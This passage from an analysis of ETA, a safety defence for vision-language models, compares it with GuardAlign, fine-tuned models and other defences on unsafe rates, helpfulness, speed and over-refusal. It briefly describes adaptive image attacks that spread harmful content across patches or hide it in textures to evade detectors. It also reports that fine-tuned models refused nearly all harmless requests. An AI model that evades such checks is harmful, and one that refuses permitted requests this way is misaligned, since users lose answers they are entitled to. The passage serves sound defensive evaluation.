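Their other criticism is that attention to the safety prefix fades. They support it with a plot of attention across LLaVA's layers, which does not directly show that attention falls as the answer gets longer. They also do not address ETA's sentence search, which cut the number of unsafe answers from 82 to 45.

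When GuardAlign only strengthened attention to the prefix, its unsafe rate on SPA-VL Harm was 32.12%, no better than the 30.94% for ETA's prefix alone. Adding patch detection lowered the rate to 10.31%, so GuardAlign's advantage seems to come mainly from blanking out parts of the image.

| Unsafe rate (%), LLaVA-1.5-7B | ETA | GuardAlign |
|---|---|---|
| SPA-VL Harm | 16.98 | 10.31 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 15.83 | 9.65 |
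| FigStep | 7.80 | 3.40 |
| FigStep with suffix | 22.60 | 15.30 |
| Noise image with suffix | 22.50 | 15.00 |

GuardAlign has the lower rate on all five tests, for this VLM and the other six. However, the ETA figures in this comparison match those in the ETA paper to two decimal places. ETA samples its candidate sentences at random, so a new run would almost certainly have given slightly different numbers. The comparison therefore does not replicate ETA's results, and any difference between the two experimental set-ups could affect the gap. GuardAlign's 10.31% also does not correspond to a whole number of answers out of 265. Averaging over several runs could explain this, but Zhu and colleagues do not mention doing so.

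One experiment produced new ETA results, using adaptive attacks on MM-SafetyBench. These attacks spread the harmful content over many patches or hid it in fine textures. Without a defence, the unsafe rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B ranged from 69.09% to 90.30%, depending on the attack. It ranged from 4.27% to 5.93% with ETA and from 2.15% to 3.65% with GuardAlign.

Zhu and colleagues designed the attacks to fool GuardAlign's patch detector, not ETA's evaluators, so the result is less encouraging for ETA than it first appears. ETA's rates are also well below the 15.83% that the ETA paper reports for the same benchmark without these attacks. An attack that makes the undefended model much less safe would not normally make the defended one safer, and Zhu and colleagues do not explain why this happened. Until there is an explanation, the experiment is weak evidence that ETA can withstand an attacker who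 adapts to it.

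## What ETA costs, and how it compares with fine-tuning

ETA rewrites an answer only when both of its checks flag a problem. Ding and colleagues compared this rule with several alternatives on LLaVA-1.5-7B. They used SPA-VL Harm to measure safety and TextVQA, a set of harmless questions about text in photographs, to measure accuracy.

| When ETA rewrites | Unsafe rate, SPA-VL Harm (%) | TextVQA accuracy (%) | Harmless cases misjudged (%) |
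|---|---|---|---|
| Never (no defence) | 46.04 | 58.20 | – |
| Image check flags | 12.45 | 55.52 | 4.44 |
| Answer check flags | 13.21 | 57.57 | 1.76 |
| Either check flags | 11.70 | 55.11 | 5.98 |
| Both checks flag (ETA) | 16.98 | 58.15 | 0.34 |

ETA's rule is about four points less safe than using one check alone, but it leaves nearly all harmless answers unchanged.

That trade gets worse as the share of harmful requests rises. If 100 out of 10,000 requests were harmful and the rates in the table held, ETA's rule would avoid about 140 needless rewrites compared with the answer check alone, but let through about four more unsafe answers. If 5,000 were harmful, it would avoid about 70 needless rewrites and let through nearly 190 more unsafe answers, so a service under constant attack would do better with the answer check alone.

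The two checks also tend to make mistakes on the same cases. Both are wrong at once on 0.34% of harmless cases, compared with about 0.08% if their mistakes were independent.

When ETA rewrites a harmless answer, it probably spoils it. With the image check alone, ETA misjudged 4.44% of cases, and accuracy on TextVQA fell by 2.68 points. Ding and colleagues do not define the misjudgement rate, but it seems to refer to the TextVQA questions. LLaVA-1.5-7B gets 58.20% of these questions right, so accuracy would fall by about 2.6 points if every rewritten answer were wrong. Rewritten answers would plausibly be marked wrong because TextVQA expects a word or two and they begin with "As an AI assistant,".

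### General ability

Ding and colleagues compared ETA with Zong and colleagues' two methods of fine-tuning on VLGuard. Both use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Posthoc-LoRA trains a finished VLM on VLGuard's safety examples and some ordinary tasks. Mixed-LoRA adds the safety examples to the visual instruction tuning data, so the model learns to answer questions about images and to refuse harmful ones at the same time.

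The table shows how each defence changed the scores of LLaVA-1.5-7B. MME scores are out of 2,000 for perception and 800 for reasoning, and the other scores are percentages. MMBench covers 20 basic abilities, ScienceQA has multiple-choice science questions, and VQAv2 has open-ended questions about images.

| Test | No defence | Posthoc-LoRA | Mixed-LoRA | ECSO | ETA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME perception | 1505.88 | −85.22 | −22.88 | −10.00 | +0.25 |
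| MME reasoning | 357.86 | −25.36 | −90.72 | +2.14 | 0.00 |
| MMBench | 64.60 | −1.28 | +3.44 | −0.77 | +0.09 |
| ScienceQA | 69.51 | −2.18 | −1.09 | −0.15 | 0.00 |
| TextVQA | 58.20 | −2.21 | −0.32 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| VQAv2 | 78.51 | −1.64 | +0.67 | −0.12 | 0.00 |

Posthoc-LoRA lowered every score. Mixed-LoRA lowered the MME reasoning score by a quarter but raised the MMBench and VQAv2 scores, so Ding and colleagues overstate the result when they say that ETA outperforms the fine-tuned models in this comparison. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, Mixed-LoRA raised MME perception by 51.12 points and VQAv2 by 0.14, and Posthoc-LoRA raised MME reasoning by 22.50. Some of Mixed-LoRA's gains and losses may come from repeating the instruction tuning rather than from the safety examples.

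ETA hardly changed either model's scores. On MMMU-Pro, a harder test that covers many academic subjects, the scores of six VLMs were the same with and without ETA to two decimal places. These results show that ETA rarely acts on harmless questions. They don't measure the quality of the answers it rewrites, because it rewrites almost none on these tests.

The tests also suit ETA's answer check because many of the questions need only a letter, a word or a short phrase, and the reward model has instructions to score such answers highly. Harmless answers of several paragraphs don't benefit from those instructions, so ETA could misjudge answers more often in ordinary conversation.

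ETA's evaluators have a clear advantage over a VLM's judgement of its own answers. Ding and colleagues used MMBench to compare ETA with the hybrid defence, which combines ECSO's self-evaluation with ETA's rewriting. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 64.08 with the hybrid and 64.69 with ETA, and InternVL-Chat-1.0-7B scored 63.76 with the hybrid and 65.21 with ETA. The choice of evaluator made little difference on the noise-image attack, so the main benefit of ETA's evaluators seems to be fewer false alarms.

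### Helpfulness

GPT-4-Turbo compared pairs of answers to the 265 questions in SPA-VL Help, the half of the SPA-VL test set that measures helpfulness. LLaVA-1.5-7B with ETA won or tied 96.6% of the comparisons against the undefended model, 80.8% against ECSO, 54.6% against Posthoc-LoRA and 56.7% against Mixed-LoRA.

The 96.6% figure, which also appears in the ETA paper's abstract, counts both wins and ties for ETA. Ties should be common, because ETA usually returns the undefended model's answer unchanged. The undefended model won only about nine of the 265 comparisons, which is good evidence that ETA seldom makes answers less helpful. But the figure does not show that ETA "significantly increases" helpfulness, as Ding and colleagues put it, because it does not separate ETA's wins from ties.

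Ties matter even more in the comparisons with fine-tuning, where the results are close. Ding and colleagues say that ties were common against ECSO and much rarer against the fine-tuned models, and that ETA still won more often than it lost. Posthoc-LoRA won 45.4% of its comparisons with ETA, so ETA can have won more often only if ties made up no more than about 9%. If ties made up 5%, ETA would have won 49.6%. With 265 questions, a lead that small could be due to chance.

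The judge considered safety as well as helpfulness. It was warned that questions and answers may be harmful, and told to choose the more helpful answer if both were harmless. ETA may therefore have won some comparisons because its answer was safer.

Zhu and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison for GuardAlign and got similar results against fine-tuning. GuardAlign won or tied 53.2% of its comparisons with Posthoc-LoRA and 55.7% with Mixed-LoRA. It won or tied 79.8% of its comparisons with ETA, so ETA gave the more helpful answer about a fifth of the time.

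### Is fine-tuning safer?

Ding and colleagues compare how ETA and fine-tuning affect helpfulness and general ability, but they give no unsafe rate for either VLGuard model, so their results can't show which approach is safer.

Zhu and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They tested a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B that was fine-tuned for safety after its normal training. Its unsafe rate on SPA-VL Harm was 12.96%, compared with 16.98% for ETA, which is about 11 fewer unsafe answers out of 265. Its TextVQA accuracy was 57.80%, compared with 58.15% for ETA. The comparison is rough because Zhu and colleagues do not say what data the fine-tuning used, and their ETA figures match those in the original ETA paper.

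A developer can combine the two approaches. When Zhu and colleagues added GuardAlign to the fine-tuned model, the unsafe rate fell to 9.37%. ETA could work with a fine-tuned model in the same way, though its benefit there is unknown.

Fine-tuning can make a model refuse far too many harmless requests. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Contextual Safety in Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, rewrote harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench into harmless ones on the same subject. For example, a request for tips on evading taxes became one for tips on reducing them legally. They generated new images for both versions and tested several defences on LLaVA-1.5-7B, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. The defences included their own inference-time method, EchoSafe, which stores safety lessons from earlier requests and adds the most relevant ones to the prompt. The ranges below cover six categories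 of harm.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0–9.2 | 99.4–100 |
| Posthoc-LoRA | 100 | 0–3.1 |
| Mixed-LoRA | 100 | 1.3–4.6 |
| ECSO | 11.0–37.1 | 99.4–100 |
| EchoSafe | 67.0–83.4 | 92.3–100 |

Both VLGuard models refused every harmful request and nearly every harmless one. Yet Posthoc-LoRA, one of the two, lost only one to two points on MMBench, TextVQA and VQAv2. Ordinary ability tests can miss severe over-refusal because their questions do not sound dangerous, so ETA's steady scores on the same tests do not rule it out.

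These refusal rates are hard to reconcile with the helpfulness results, because a model that refused nearly everything would not beat ETA on about 45% of questions, as Posthoc-LoRA did. The SPA-VL Help questions may sound less suspicious than the rewritten ones, or the two teams may have used different versions of the fine-tuned model.

More recent training methods avoid this problem better. *SaFeR-VLM* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning on about 10,000 examples to train Qwen2.5-VL to reason about safety before it answers. During training, the model had to explain what was wrong with its unsafe answers and correct them. Averaged over six benchmarks, the 7B version's safety score rose from 49.26 to 81.91 and its helpfulness score from 73.29 to 84.45. The best of three inference-time defences reached 55.01 for safety, while ECSO lowered the score to 41.69.

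Two of the six benchmarks come from datasets that also supplied training examples, but the safety score rose on the other four as well. But training does not guarantee an improvement. Another Qwen2.5-VL-7B model in the same comparison, trained with a different method, scored 42.74 for safety, which is worse than the model with no defence.

Neither study includes ETA in its main comparison. ECSO is a poor substitute, since ETA had the lower unsafe rate in most direct comparisons between the two. These studies show that training can now achieve better results than VLGuard, so ETA's narrow win over VLGuard in helpfulness is little evidence of how it would compare with a model like SaFeR-VLM.

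### Time and memory

ETA adds little time on harmless questions. Ding and colleagues measured the delay on MMBench and ScienceQA with two VLMs, which took 0.22 to 0.52 seconds per answer without a defence. ETA added 0.05 to 0.14 seconds, while ECSO added 0.16 to 0.92. ETA's delay was still an increase of 22% to 64% because the answers were so short.

Harmful requests take much longer because ETA rewrites many of the answers. Zhu and colleagues timed LLaVA-1.5-7B on full benchmarks, using the same type of graphics card as Ding and colleagues.

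| Running time, LLaVA-1.5-7B | SPA-VL Harm | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 37 min | 5 h 02 min |
| GuardAlign | 42 min | 5 h 28 min |
| ETA | 2 h 30 min | 13 h 40 min |

If each run covered the test set once, ETA raised the average time per answer from about 8 seconds to 34 on SPA-VL Harm and from about 11 to 29 on MM-SafetyBench. Rewriting presumably takes most of the extra time, since ETA generates five candidates for every sentence. GuardAlign avoids this because the VLM writes only one answer.

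A user may notice another delay. Chatbots often display an answer while the model is still writing it, but ETA's reward model can only score a complete answer. Under the two-flag rule, a service could skip the reward model and display the first answer immediately if the image check does not flag the picture. However, ETA's published algorithm runs both checks every time.

ETA also needs memory for the reward model. Ding and colleagues give no figure, but the reward model's 8 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up about 16 GB, slightly more than a 7-billion-parameter VLM at the same precision. A company running many copies of a VLM could share one reward model among them. Someone running a single VLM on a home computer would need about twice as much memory as without ETA.

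Unlike ETA, fine-tuning requires data and training up front, but this work is done once, and a model like Posthoc-LoRA then needs no extra checks when it answers. For example, if training took 100 hours on one graphics card and ETA added 0.1 seconds to every request, ETA would use the same amount of computing time after 3.6 million requests. If 1% of requests were harmful and each of those took another 25 seconds, ETA would reach that total after about a million requests, and the harmful ones would account for most of the extra time.

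Fine-tuning compares less favourably with ETA if the developer changes models often, because each new VLM needs its own training run, whereas ETA can be applied to a new VLM without training. Some newer trained defences also add time to each response, because the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. SaFeR-VLM does this, and so does the model in *SaFeR-ToolKit* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026), which records steps for examining the image, working out the user's intent and deciding how to respond.

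### Does ETA block harmless questions?

Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) write in *EcoAlign* that methods that filter or guide a model's output are often brittle, and that they reduce usefulness by "overcautiously blocking benign prompts". They give evaluate-then-align frameworks as an example, citing ETA, but did not test ETA. They compared their own method, which searches for a safe and useful line of reasoning within a computing budget, with the undefended model, two prompting methods and a filter called VLM-Guard.

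Their results do support the criticism of VLM-Guard, which lowered all three usefulness scores on all five models they tested. Xu and colleagues similarly report that guard-based defences often increase safety but sharply reduce helpfulness. EcoAlign largely avoids this loss of helpfulness, but at 13 to 39 times the cost of the undefended model, compared with 1.4 to 3.1 times for VLM-Guard.

The available evidence suggests that ETA is not overcautious in this way. It misjudged only 0.34% of harmless cases, and the undefended model gave a more helpful answer on only 3.4% of the SPA-VL Help questions. The second figure is more convincing because those questions come from a safety dataset and do not all have one-word answers. Ding and colleagues' crime-prevention example also supports this, although one example can't show how often ETA leaves such answers unchanged.

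Harmless questions about alarming pictures are the hardest case for ETA. If the image check flags nearly all of the pictures, ETA relies almost entirely on the answer check to avoid false alarms. On TextVQA, the answer check alone misjudged 1.76% of cases, about five times as many as both checks together, and most of those answers were only a few words long. The paired requests from Zhang, He and colleagues would be a good test of how ETA handles longer answers to questions that only sound dangerous.
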